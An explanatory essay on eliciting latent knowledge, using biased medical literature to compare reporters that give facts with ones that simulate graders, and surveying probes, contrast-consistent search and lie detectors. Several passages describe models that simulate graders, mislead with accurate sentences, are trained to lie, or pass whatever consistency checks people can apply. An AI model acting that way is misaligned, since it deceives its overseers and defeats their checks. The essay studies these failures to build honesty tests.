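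A text predictor is trained on documents instead of footage. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn et al., 2023) describes a language model's "camera" as everything between the world and the training text: what people put on the internet, and how developers collect and filter it. Journals that don't publish negative results are part of this camera. A direct translator would report the predictor's own estimate of how well a drug works, while a human simulator would report what a reader of the journals would conclude.

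### Three ways to label 1,000 questions

Suppose the consensus in the literature is right on 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether treatments work, and wrong on the other 50. Assume for now that the predictor holds the right answer to all of them. A reporter of facts gives the predictor's answers, and a reporter of consensus gives the literature's.

| Labels used in training | Reporter of facts | Reporter of consensus |
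|---|---|---|
| The consensus answer to all 1,000 | 95% | 100% |
| The 950 only, with the other 50 left out | 100% | 100% |
| The 950, plus correct answers to the 50 from replications | 100% | 95% |

If the labels come from textbooks, training favours a reporter that gives the consensus over one that gives the facts. More labels of the same kind make this worse, since 100,000 questions would include 5,000 that count against the reporter that gives the facts. Careless slips by the labellers do less harm, because no reporter can predict them. Publication bias, however, is systematic, and Christiano and colleagues point out that a human simulator can copy any systematic error.

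In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a formal version of this. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the system itself considers most probable. A system is "robustly capable" if it does as well as possible on its training objective however circumstances change. They show that if the grader makes mistakes that a system can learn, every robustly capable system will simulate the grader. No real network is that capable, but the theorem shows that labels containing such mistakes favour simulating the grader.

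If the 50 questions are left out, the labels favour neither reporter. A second theorem from Friedl and colleagues covers this case. If the grader makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, and the training procedure does not favour any one of the systems that do equally well in training, then training may produce a simulator of the grader. Their example is a system that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels. The labels are all correct, but the engineer would miss certain subtle bugs, so a system that predicts the engineer's verdict does as well in training as one that finds the bugs. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* makes the same point about language models. If the list of answers contains no errors, training on it does not favour the truth over what the questioner believes.

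The theorem shows only that a trained reporter may give the consensus, and gives no probability that it will. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly, because the predictor has already inferred what is going on and translating that may be the most natural way to answer. So leaving out the 50 questions is clearly better than labelling them with the consensus, though the outcome then depends on what the network learns most easily. It's also hard, because nobody knows in advance which 50 to leave out. A cautious labeller would have to omit every question whose answer rests on selectively published results alone.

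Correct labels from replications can put the reporter of facts ahead of the reporter of consensus, but this depends on how the labeller treats the questions that replications don't settle. If replications settle only 10 of the 50 questions and the labeller leaves out the other 40, the reporter of facts scores 100% and the reporter of consensus 99%. If the labeller keeps those 40 with their consensus answers, the reporter of facts scores 96% and the reporter of consensus still scores 99%. A reporter that gives the fact where a replication exists and the consensus everywhere else would then score 100%. Adding good labels to bad ones can therefore teach a reporter to predict which kind of label a question received.

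The labeller can also give the corrected questions more weight. If each of the 50 corrected questions counts 19 times, together they count as much as the other 950, and a reporter that gives the consensus scores only 50%.

Replications can also supply systematically wrong labels. In the earlier example of a treatment with a true effect of 0.2, four replications in five failed because they were too small. If the labeller marks a claim as false whenever a replication fails, the reporter learns to predict whether a replication would succeed instead of whether the treatment works. Small replications miss weak effects more often than strong ones, so a reporter can learn this pattern of errors too. The labels should come from large replications, and inconclusive replications should yield no label. For imperfect data, Christiano and colleagues similarly suggest penalising an answer only when it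 is unambiguously worse than some alternative.

Even if all 50 labels are correct, a reporter that doesn't always give the facts could still match them. In the vault example, Christiano and colleagues consider having a person tamper with the camera and then label the scene, since that person knows things an observer would miss. Their counterexample is a reporter that reasons as a very thorough observer would, checking for every trick a human could think of. The equivalent here is a reporter that answers as a good methodologist would, distrusting small studies with surprising results that barely reach significance. It could get all 1,000 questions right, and it would fail only where the predictor has evidence that the methodologist would overlook or misread. Christiano and colleagues reject such a reporter because they worry about systems that understand far more than people do. But it would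 be a large improvement on the consensus for someone who wants to know whether a drug works.

The argument also depends heavily on the assumption that the predictor holds the right answer to every question. If the predictor is right on only 30 of the 50, an honest reporter scores 98%. A reporter that reads the study's size from the predictor's internal state and computes its own correction might score higher, and training would then favor it. Its answers would be more accurate than the predictor's own, so they would not be evidence of what the predictor held to be true, or of whether it kept facts and selection separate before anyone trained the reporter.

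### Penalties on how the reporter works

Several reporters can get the same score, so Christiano and colleagues also consider penalties that depend on how a reporter arrives at its answers. For each penalty, they look for a counterexample, which is a possible predictor for which the penalty would still select the wrong reporter. To keep the cases simple, they assume that the predictor and the human labellers both reason with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables with arrows showing how the variables depend on each other.

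A penalty on complexity may favor a direct translator over a human simulator in the vault example, but it favors the simulator once the predictor is large enough. The simulator needs a complete model of how people reason about the scene, and that model stays the same size however large the predictor gets. The translator needs only a rule for finding each human concept among the predictor's variables, but if the predictor tracks individual atoms, even the rule for counting the people in a room may be very complicated.

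With a text predictor, this penalty could backfire much sooner. The predictor has to compute what papers will report to predict them, so a reporter of consensus can often copy a result that the network has already computed. The vault's predictor forecasts footage, so it doesn't need to forecast what viewers will make of it. Christiano and colleagues do warn that a reporter that shares parameters with the predictor might be biased towards imitating people.

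A penalty on computation time should favour the translator because it can reuse what the predictor has already inferred, while a simulator has to reason through the scene again as a person would. The penalty can fail when the training questions need only easy human reasoning. The simulator's computation time is then fixed, but the translator may have to read more variables as the predictor grows, perhaps up to ten trillion. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about this penalty than about the one on complexity, because harder training questions might make simulation too slow. That seems unlikely to work for well-known drugs, because the textbooks already contain the conclusion and the network only has to recall it.

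"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also proposes penalising a reporter for relying on variables that the predictor computes late. A human simulator needs the predicted footage, which is computed last, while a translator needs only the predictor's earlier representation of the theft. In the counterexample, a thief tampers with the camera and then steals the diamond only if nobody will ever be able to tell. After the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it will be safe is still uncertain. A reporter can therefore save computation by answering "safe" as soon as either the diamond is sure to be safe or people are sure to believe that it is. If this shortcut never gives a wrong answer in training, the penalty favours it.

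The same situation arises with a journal that prints no negative results. Once the predictor has identified the journal, it can be certain the next article will report success, before it has worked out anything about the drug. A reporter under pressure to use only early variables would therefore do best to report the article's verdict.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then invited other people to propose solutions. *ELK prize results* describes the main families among the 197 proposals, for which ARC awarded $274,000 in total. One family tries to rule out the human simulator by penalising a reporter if another model can use its internal state to predict what people will believe. ARC's counterexample is a scrambled simulator, which gives the same answers but has an internal state that no other model can use. If simulating people is much simpler than translating, it may still be simpler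 after the scrambling. In a biased literature, the penalty would also fall on an honest reporter. The facts predict the consensus on 950 of the 1,000 questions, so an honest reporter's internal state would also help another model predict what readers believe.

Checks for consistency across cases seem better suited to published research. In the vault, people might notice that a reporter describes tampering in one scene but not in an almost identical one where the tampering is invisible. For drugs, a tester can take one trial and change only the journal's publication policy. The reporter's answer about the drug should stay the same if it reports facts, but would tend to change if it reports the consensus. Christiano and colleagues object that a reporter could learn to look consistent on whatever checks people can apply, which may be easier than translating, though they describe this argument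 as far from watertight.

All these counterexamples describe what a possible predictor could do. ARC wants a method that works in the worst case, because one that works on current systems might fail on more capable ones with little warning. The counterexamples don't show that a network trained on medical journals would learn a scrambled simulator. A reporter that simply gives the consensus is a much more likely failure.

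### The problem since 2021

In the 2021 report, Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution is possible, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. The problem was still open in 2026. Friedl and colleagues offer no solution, and leave practical training methods and tests on models with deliberately hidden knowledge to future work.

The "impossibility" in their title is narrower than it sounds. Their theorem covers only training that depends on how a system behaves, so it doesn't rule out methods that examine how a reporter computes its answers. It also shows only that such training can't guarantee an honest system, so a method that usually worked would be consistent with it. Within those limits the theorem is quite general, and it applies even to systems that only answer questions, such as the proposed "Scientist AI". They also assume that the developers and the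 system describe the world with the same variables, which is reasonable for a drug's average effect but perhaps not for a very advanced system's understanding of physics.

ARC now works mainly on what happens inside networks. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, back as its executive director, describes a plan to find mechanistic explanations for what networks do and use them to detect and address misalignment. He calls the plan an ambitious bet. Other researchers look for a model's knowledge directly in its activations, for example with contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels, or with the probes in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023).

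### How a biased literature differs from the vault

Medicine and psychology have some labels that don't depend on the consensus, such as the FDA's reviews and large replications. Almost any claim about a treatment's effect can be tested again if someone pays for it, whereas in the worst case that ARC considers, nobody can check the reporter's answers. The questions also use familiar concepts, so people who disagree about whether an antidepressant beats placebo mostly agree on what beating placebo would mean.

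A literature also normally contains nothing that searches for the reporter's weak points. The vault's AI compares many plans and picks the one that looks best, so it is likely to find the rare plan that fools everyone. Journals are biased, but their editors don't choose papers to mislead a particular network. This advantage would disappear if an AI system used the reporter to choose among thousands of hypotheses, because the highest-rated hypotheses would include a disproportionate share of the reporter's mistakes.

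But the independent labels cover only part of science. The FDA's files concern drugs that companies wanted to sell in the United States, and replicators choose findings that are important, doubtful or cheap to test. A reporter could learn to give facts in these areas and the consensus in all others, which is the situation in Friedl and colleagues' second theorem. To check for this, a tester could train a reporter on labels from psychology and test it on the antidepressant trials. The tester should separately score the questions on which the consensus is wrong, because a reporter of consensus would get all of them wrong and still be right 95% of the time on a random sample like the 1,000 questions above.

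Labels from published replications are also weaker if the predictor was trained on the replications, because its training text then includes experts changing their minds about the findings that failed to replicate. A reporter that gives the latest expert opinion would match the corrected labels but still repeat the uncorrected consensus on findings that nobody has re-examined. Replications published after the predictor's training data ended avoid this problem, as they do for test cases.

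Where the training text doesn't determine a fact, an honest reporter can only report the predictor's prior. If independent labels later show that the prior was wrong, training on them may be well worth doing, but it gives the system new evidence rather than eliciting what the predictor already believed.

### Asking the predictor for a different document

A reporter may not be necessary. Hubinger and colleagues ask what people could safely do with a powerful predictor if nobody solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. They propose conditioning it, which in the simplest case means giving it the opening of a document and letting it predict the rest. To learn about a drug, people could use the opening of a study that would have been published whatever it found, such as a trial in which many hospitals registered a joint plan, treated 5,000 people per group and committed to publishing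 the results.

Under some conditions, this gives the same number as an honest reporter. A study's estimate is the true effect plus an error that averages zero, if the study is well designed. If nothing selects the study for its result, then for a predictor that has read the opening,

expected reported effect = expected true effect

In the selective journal from the earlier example, these two quantities were 0.50 and 0.20. For the unselected trial they are equal, so a perfect predictor's prediction of the trial report is also its best estimate of the drug's effect. A network that has learned to predict each genre separately would instead predict the effect that such trials typically report, regardless of the drug.

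The predictor still returns a prediction of text, and the opening is evidence for that prediction. Hubinger and colleagues call this an observation conditional. Users can condition on a document that presents itself as a replication report, but not on the fact that an honest replication took place. The predictor then infers what kind of world would contain such a document.

The existence of a replication report can change the predictor's answer. Suppose the predictor gives a claim a 60% chance of being true, and false claims are twice as likely as true ones to attract a replication because other researchers have heard doubts that never reached print. Learning that a replication report exists then lowers the probability to 43%. With 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, the predictor should expect the replication to succeed 37% of the time, rather than 50% without this inference. Both figures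 are correct, but for different questions, and only the 50% reflects what the predictor believed before it read the report's opening. A user could avoid most of the shift by stating in the opening that the replicators drew their claims at random from all published articles.

The document may also not be what it appears to be. Hubinger and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that no single solution exists. When they put "ARC Technical Report" before the title, it wrote an introduction claiming that the report presented a full solution. They couldn't tell whether this was the model's best attempt or just a prediction of what such a report would claim. The same doubt applies when a model writes a replication report that states a figure confidently.

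A more detailed opening makes a parody or a fake less likely. Developers could also attach each document's date and web address to the training text, so that users can ask for a page from a particular registry. But Hubinger and colleagues note that this metadata is only another observation, which someone could have faked or mislabelled. Their best guess was that models at the time, when asked for a text from a later year, mostly wrote what someone in the present would write under that date. A replication report "from 2035" may therefore contain today's expectations about the drug. Hubinger and colleagues are also unsure how well the idea of a pure predictor fits assistants.

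Conditioning is enough when an unselected study could measure the fact, the predictor has learned how such studies come out, and the opening reveals little about the claim. Many questions about average treatment effects could meet these conditions, but questions about flaws that all the studies share can't. Suppose patients in antidepressant trials can often tell from the side effects that they are getting the drug, and rate their mood higher as a result. Every trial, published or not, would then overstate the drug's effect. A predictor might represent this flaw and still have to predict the overstated figure, just as the vault's predictor has to predict a picture of the diamond even when it represents a screen in front of the camera.

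*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to get better answers than the best available document gives. It trains a model on examples labeled with oversight of varying quality, then asks it for the answers that an "ideal" evaluator would approve. For drugs, the levels of oversight might run from a single small trial through a regulator's review to a replication in many hospitals, and the user would ask for a level above all of them. If better studies consistently come closer to the truth, a model could learn to extrapolate that trend. But no training example has a label from the ideal evaluator, so a model that predicts what people imagine an ideal evaluator would say fits the examples equally well.

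## Looking for the separation in a model's activations

A network whose text always follows the published record may still compute something more accurate while producing that text. Researchers look for it in the network's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces for each token.

### What a linear probe finds

Their usual tool is the linear probe. A researcher runs a network on many statements labelled true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country". The researcher records one layer's activations near the end of each statement, where the network has taken in all of it. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products, and converts the sum into a probability:

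p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b, but not the network, until p is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, which researchers call a "truth direction".

If a probe is accurate on new statements, the activations contain information that distinguishes true statements from false ones and that a weighted sum can extract. The statements must be new because a layer can have several thousand activations, and a probe with that many weights can reproduce almost any labels, even random ones, for a few hundred statements.

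Even on new statements, a probe's accuracy doesn't show that the network uses the information or that the probe detects truth. A probe that had learned to detect unpopular claims would also correctly label "Rome is the name of a country" as false.

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested probes on negated sentences. The probes, small neural networks slightly more flexible than a weighted sum, had apparently learned a property that only resembled truth. After training on plain statements about other topics, they judged only 37% to 41% of negated scientific statements correctly, which is worse than guessing. They judged about 82% of the plain versions correctly, so a probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored about 18% on the negated ones. These probes therefore seem to have partly ignored it.

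Levinstein and Herrmann then added the scientific facts to the training data in their plain form, along with 550 negated statements about companies. The new probes still classified only 53% to 60% of the negated facts correctly. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that more varied examples would probably produce better probes. For published research, those examples would have to include claims on which the consensus is wrong.

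### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid using labels, since human labels contain mistakes. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

For each yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", they write one text that answers "Yes" and another that answers "No", and record the network's activations for both. From each "Yes" text they subtract the average of all the "Yes" texts, and they do the same for "No", so that the difference between the two words no longer stands out. A linear probe then gives the "Yes" text a probability p⁺ of being true and the "No" text a probability p⁻. Training minimises the average over all questions of

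loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left-hand term penalises inconsistency, since the two probabilities should add up to 1. The right-hand term penalises indecision, since one of the two should be close to 0. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. With only the left-hand term, a probe could output 0.5 for everything and have zero loss; the right-hand term raises that loss to 0.25 per question. The left-hand term is needed because a probe could otherwise minimise the loss by assigning both answers a probability of 0 every time.

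Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ leaves the loss unchanged, so training doesn't determine which side of the probe means "yes". Burns and colleagues chose whichever interpretation scored higher on the test questions.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" reports results for CCS on six models and ten sets of questions. Without the one model that had already trained on most of the questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after a correction for their tendency to favour one answer. A probe trained with labels was right 83.7% of the time.

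In another result, starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions lowered the accuracy of a model called UnifiedQA from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This could mean that the model's answers differed from its beliefs, but the prompt may have hurt UnifiedQA just by being unusual. Correctly answered questions at the start had a similar effect, and the wrongly answered ones had little effect on most of the other models.

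CCS can fail to separate truth from consensus in a biased literature because the consensus can be as coherent as the truth. Its penalty for indecision even favours a probe that reads the consensus over one that reads the network's own estimate wherever the papers are one-sided and the fact is uncertain. Suppose the network estimates a 70% chance that a drug works, while 94% of the papers report that it does. The penalty on this question is 0.3² = 0.09 for a probe that reads the estimate and 0.06² = 0.0036 for a probe that reads the share of positive papers.

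### Other features that obey the same logic

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that any rule that answers "yes" or "no" to each question can satisfy CCS, even one that only checks whether the question's third letter is a vowel. If p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 wherever the rule answers "yes", and the reverse wherever it answers "no", both terms of the loss are exactly zero.

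The proof shows only that such probes are possible, not that a weighted sum of activations could express them or that training would find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They used Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and the task was to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%). Many of the CCS probes instead identified the added word perfectly.

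In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, again chosen at random. The probes learned her opinion instead of the review's content. The prompt described Alice as an expert everyone agrees with, so her opinion was in effect a consensus. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" occurred twice. In a third version, the prompt left out Alice's opinion on the case at hand but described her as always giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then got the companies wrong and everything else right.

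They also tested the probes on questions where popular belief is often wrong. The probes did poorly with a plain prompt and better when the prompt included an instruction to answer literally or a story about a professor who avoids common myths. If a probe read the model's own knowledge, its accuracy should not depend on these additions.

Burns suggested in 2022 that a network contains only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them all and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues think there are many, because a network can predict internet text better if it represents what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe. The argument is strongest for the scientific consensus, which a network needs to predict almost any text about science.

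*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes sorting the activations into clusters and normalising each cluster separately, so that whatever distinguishes the clusters no longer stands out. This could well remove the effect of a stray "Banana". It is less promising for removing the effect of the consensus, because the consensus agrees with the truth on most claims, and removing it could remove most of the truth signal too.

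### Models that err on cue

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, by Mallen and colleagues, tests probes on models that the researchers had taught to make mistakes. They finetuned eight open models on each of 12 sets of questions. The training answers were correct when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt, but followed a systematic error when "Bob" appeared. In the addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high.

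The researchers trained probes only on Alice's prompts. On those prompts, a probe that reads the correct answer does as well as one that reads the answer the network is about to give, much like the direct translator and the human simulator. The two probes perform differently on Bob's prompts. In the hardest version, the probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

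A probe trained to predict Bob's answers had an AUROC of 0.53 against the truth on his hard questions, while a probe trained on the truth had 0.87 on Alice's hard questions. The best probe trained on Alice's easy questions reached 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, closing about 75% of the gap between those two scores. When probes didn't have to generalize from easy to hard questions, the best method closed 89% of the gap.

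Probes on the middle layers were the most reliable. In later layers, they sometimes tracked the network's upcoming output instead of the truth. This would make sense if the network first works out the answer and then converts it into what Bob would say. In a text predictor, an estimate of the fact may therefore be easiest to find in the middle layers, before the network has computed what the article will report.

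CCS did worse than the probes trained with labels. It closed 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained the way its inventors intended, on all the questions. But CCS rarely switched to copying the network's output, and Mallen and colleagues think a method that used labels and also rarely switched could work well.

These results are good evidence that a network can represent the truth while it writes something else. They are weaker evidence that it can do so when trained on a selected record, because these models had the correct answers in their training data. The finetuning data gave the right answers whenever Alice appeared, and the models had presumably read plenty of correct arithmetic and geography before that. If a drug has appeared only in selective journals, the training data may never have included the right answer.

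Some of Bob's errors also depend on the truth. A network has to work out the correct sum to detect that a sum's first digit is one too high. But it can predict a positive article in a selective journal without estimating how well the drug works. This can't be the whole explanation, because the best method also worked on a set of questions where Bob's answer depends only on whether a sentence contains words such as "not" or "never". It closed 86% of the gap on those questions, compared with 81% for addition.

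A closer version of this experiment would use regulators' reviews in place of Alice and journal abstracts in place of Bob. A researcher would train the probe on the network's activations as it processes the openings of reviews, then test the probe on the openings of abstracts about other drugs. If the probe still ranked the drugs by how well they work, the network would be representing an estimate of each drug's effectiveness even when processing a kind of document that conceals it.

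### True, false and neither

A network may also have no belief about a claim, and a probe that can only classify claims as true or false can't detect that. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) created test statements about things that don't exist, such as a drug called Alostat that treats "candigemia". Common probes often confidently labelled these statements true or false.

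Their own probe gives separate probabilities for true, false and neither, and it examines every word of a statement instead of only the last. On 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, it outperformed the older probes and kept more of its accuracy when they trained it on one topic and tested it on another. The directions for truth and falsehood were closer to being at right angles than to being opposites, scoring 1.93 on a measure that equals 1 for exact opposites and 2 for right angles.

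A probe that reliably labeled claims "neither" when the published record leaves them open would be very useful. But Alostat never appeared in the network's training data, which includes a great deal about heavily promoted drugs whose failed trials are missing from the record. A probe that detects unfamiliar names would label claims about Alostat "neither" but could still label claims about such a promoted drug "true". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say they have not yet tested their probe on ambiguous facts.

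The medical part of their test also can't distinguish facts from consensus. Its statements have the form "this drug is indicated for the treatment of that disease", with answers from a drug database. A drug is "indicated" for a disease if regulators or doctors have accepted it as a treatment, so the true answer is more or less by definition the accepted one.

### One-sided data and unanswerable questions

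Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods under conditions that were mostly absent from earlier tests. Published research meets all of these conditions. Some of the methods used no labels, and others used labels only for an easier task.

Some tests used data in which another feature stands out more than truth. When the prompt for a maths problem included a character agreeing with one of two solutions, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. Nearly every method sorted statements from a fact-checking website by political leaning, even when the question in the prompt was whether they were correct. The one exception was a group of methods that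 combined many probes.

They also unbalanced the training data. When every training solution to the maths problems was correct, CCS got markedly worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. When every solution was incorrect, it did about as well as before or better, which surprised the researchers. In another task, the methods had to spot malicious computer commands after training on examples that were at least 99% harmless. Only a probe trained on labelled examples of a different, easy task exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, and it did so only with the larger of two models. A set of journal articles in which 94% of trials succeed is about as one-sided as some of these training sets.

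Finally, they mixed maths solutions with political value judgments, which have no correct answer that a model could know. A good method should give confident scores for the maths and undecided ones for the politics. The maths would account for 50% of the total spread in the scores if a method's scores were equally confident for both. No method without labels for the maths reached 60%.

Canavan and colleagues admit that the mixture is artificial, but selective publication produces questions with the same difficulty. In the earlier example of a single claim with an unknown selection rule, a sensible reader would keep the starting estimate of 10% however much they read. A probe that classifies such a claim as true with high confidence is probably detecting that the published literature supports it. Canavan and colleagues found that combining methods only partly helped.

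### Lie detectors and accurate articles

Results from probes used to detect lies bear on whether a probe can read what a model believes. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested detectors on 13 models trained to write the opposite of what they believed, after checking those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that had only been prompted to lie. Another model that read the reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers), partly because Cooney's check favoured beliefs that show up in the reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which published the study, adds that earlier models trained to lie often did not hold the beliefs attributed to them, so results from them are hard to interpret.

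A selected record can mislead without containing a false sentence. Berger (2026) found in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some language models can reliably deceive in this way too. Anthropic points out that a lie detector only scores assertions, so even a perfect detector of false sentences would flag none of the 37 antidepressant articles that accurately reported successful trials. The researcher therefore has to give the probe a claim about the drug, such as "this drug beats placebo by more than 0.35 standard deviations", rather than about what a trial found.

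Developers have also trained language models to take another network's activations as input and answer questions about them. Such a model is a kind of reporter, so its answers depend on the labels in the same way. It has usually been trained on the literature too, so if the activations reveal only which drug the text is about, it can supply the consensus from its own training. A tester could rule this out by using invented drugs that appear only in the training text of the network under study.

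### Claims on which truth and consensus differ

To find out whether a probe has learned truth or consensus, a researcher can label claims by whether they are true and whether the consensus accepts them. The researcher trains the probe only on claims where the two labels match, then tests it on claims where they differ.

Suppose there are 1,000 claims about treatments, with the numbers shown in the table. A truth probe detects whether a claim is true, and a consensus probe detects whether the literature accepts it. A sceptical probe classifies a claim as true only if the literature accepts it and the studies behind it look solid. Each probe is slightly unreliable, so it is right 90% of the time on claims where the property it tracks gives the right answer, and 10% of the time on other claims.

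| Claims | Number | Truth probe | Consensus probe | Sceptical probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and accepted | 600 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| False and rejected | 350 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| False but accepted | 40 | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| True but rejected | 10 | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| All claims | 1,000 | 90% | 86% | 89% |

On a random sample, the three probes look almost the same. Claims that are false but accepted identify the consensus probe, but identifying the sceptical one requires claims that are true but rejected. The latter are harder to collect because publication bias mostly makes treatments look better than they are. A researcher could look for small but real treatment effects that a few undersized replications had discredited and a large trial later confirmed.

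The consensus has to be the one in the network's own training text, so the best cases are again claims that large studies settled after the training data ended.

If the probe scores low where truth and consensus differ, the network may contain no estimate of the fact, or the probe may have missed it because the consensus was easier to read. To distinguish these possibilities for Bob, Mallen and colleagues trained another probe directly on the correct answers in his prompts. It did almost as well as the probe for Alice's prompts, so the activations did contain information about the truth. The same test here would need hundreds of claims on which the consensus is wrong, because a probe with thousands of weights can fit 50 of them even if the activations contain no information about the truth.

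### Changing one quantity at a time

A probe that passes this test might still detect information the network never uses. To check, a researcher can change the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the output changes.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad did this with statements such as "The city of Riga is in Latvia". They cut each statement off just before the last word, pushed the activations towards "true" or "false", and measured how the probability of "Latvia" changed. They then subtracted the change for a random ending of the same length, to remove effects that the push has on all words. At the strongest push, the remaining effect was 0.44 standard deviations for the truth direction from their own probe and 0.16 for the direction from a simple comparison of averages. It was 0.41 for an older probe designed to handle negation, although that probe transferred poorly to new topics.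 So a direction can strongly affect the output without reliably distinguishing true statements from false ones.

For a selected record, a researcher can change two supposed quantities, the true effect and the strength of selection, and watch two forecasts. The table shows the forecasts of a network that represents fact and selection separately. It uses the earlier small study, with 50 people per group and a journal that prints only significant positive results.

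| Change to the activations | Forecast for the article | Forecast for a replication |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Selection switched off | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| True effect raised from 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Switching off selection should change the article forecast and leave the replication forecast alone, but that result would not be enough to show that the network keeps fact and selection apart. A network that predicts each genre separately could have one number for what articles report and another for what replications report, and altering the first would produce the same pattern. Raising the true effect is a better test. In a network that keeps fact and selection apart, this single change raises the replication forecast by 0.20 and the article forecast by only 0.05, because selection has already pushed the article's figure up. A network that predicts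 each genre separately has no single quantity that would change both forecasts in this way.

The researcher should make these changes before the network has read any result for the treatment, because after a positive article the strength of selection should also affect the forecast for the replication. It would be sensible to track an unrelated forecast too, such as the participants' average age, in case the changes disrupt the network's forecasts in general. The changes should be no larger than the natural differences between texts about selective and unselective journals, since a larger one could put the network into a state it never enters on its own.

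### A synthetic literature

Few claims in real literatures have known answers, but a researcher can also invent a literature in which every fact and every selection rule is known. The researcher makes up several thousand treatments, decides at random which ones work, and simulates the trials. An open journal prints every result, while a selective journal prints every positive result and one in ten negative results. For some treatments, a registry also lists every trial, so the text contains evidence of how each journal selects results. The researcher then trains a network from scratch on these documents.

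Suppose that half of the treatments work, and that a trial has a 60% chance of a positive result if the treatment works and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Researchers keep testing each treatment until three results are published. (With a fixed number of trials per treatment, the number of papers would reveal how many results were missing.) One treatment has three positive papers in the open journal, and another has three in the selective journal. Apart from the treatments' names, the papers could be identical. A reader who ignores selection would give both treatments a 96% chance of working. A reader who knows the journals' rules would give the first a 96% chance and the second a 69% chance.

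The researcher would train one probe on the network's activations to predict whether a treatment works and another to predict how selective the journal is. The treatment probe should train only on treatments in the open journal. If it also trained on labels for the selective journal, it could learn to correct for selection itself, and its success wouldn't show that the network makes the correction. When tested on treatments with three positive papers in the selective journal, the probe should give probabilities near 69% if the network adjusts for selection and near 96% if the network just counts positive papers. The researcher should compare these probabilities with the ideal reader's rather than with the truth, since 31% of those treatments don't work and there is no way to tell which from the text.

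Researchers could then change the activations to test whether the network uses the two quantities separately, since they could calculate exactly how far each forecast should move. Shai and colleagues found an ideal reader's probabilities inside small transformers, which suggests that the method is practical. A positive result would show that training on text can produce the separation, though only in a network that had read nothing but short, uniform reports.

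The researcher could also remove the registry and allow only one paper per treatment. As in worlds A and B, the selective journal's high share of positive papers could then equally well mean that it covers better treatments. If the probe still gave lower probabilities for the selective journal, the network would have favoured selection as the explanation without evidence for it. If the probe gave the same probabilities for both journals, the network would have left selection out of its estimate. Repeating the experiment with networks of different sizes would show which explanation they favour when the training text fits both, as it does for many real treatments.

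## Marking claims and facts separately in the training data

Ordinary text has no labels showing which sentences state facts and which only report what someone chose to publish. Developers could add such labels before training, so that the network doesn't have to discover the distinction on its own.

### The Scientist AI design

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a detailed plan for marking claims and facts separately in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their "Scientist AI" would answer questions with probabilities and have no goals of its own. They worry that networks trained to imitate human writing also pick up human drives, such as self-preservation, so they want a predictor that explains what people write instead of imitating it.

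In the first stage, called epistemic contextualization, software rewrites every source as statements that are either true or false, and marks each one as a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation records a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven result. A communication act records that a particular source said something, with the venue and date. For example, one records that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. This record is true because the FAQ did state this, whether or not the Earth is accelerating upwards. Most text becomes communication acts, including published scientific theories.

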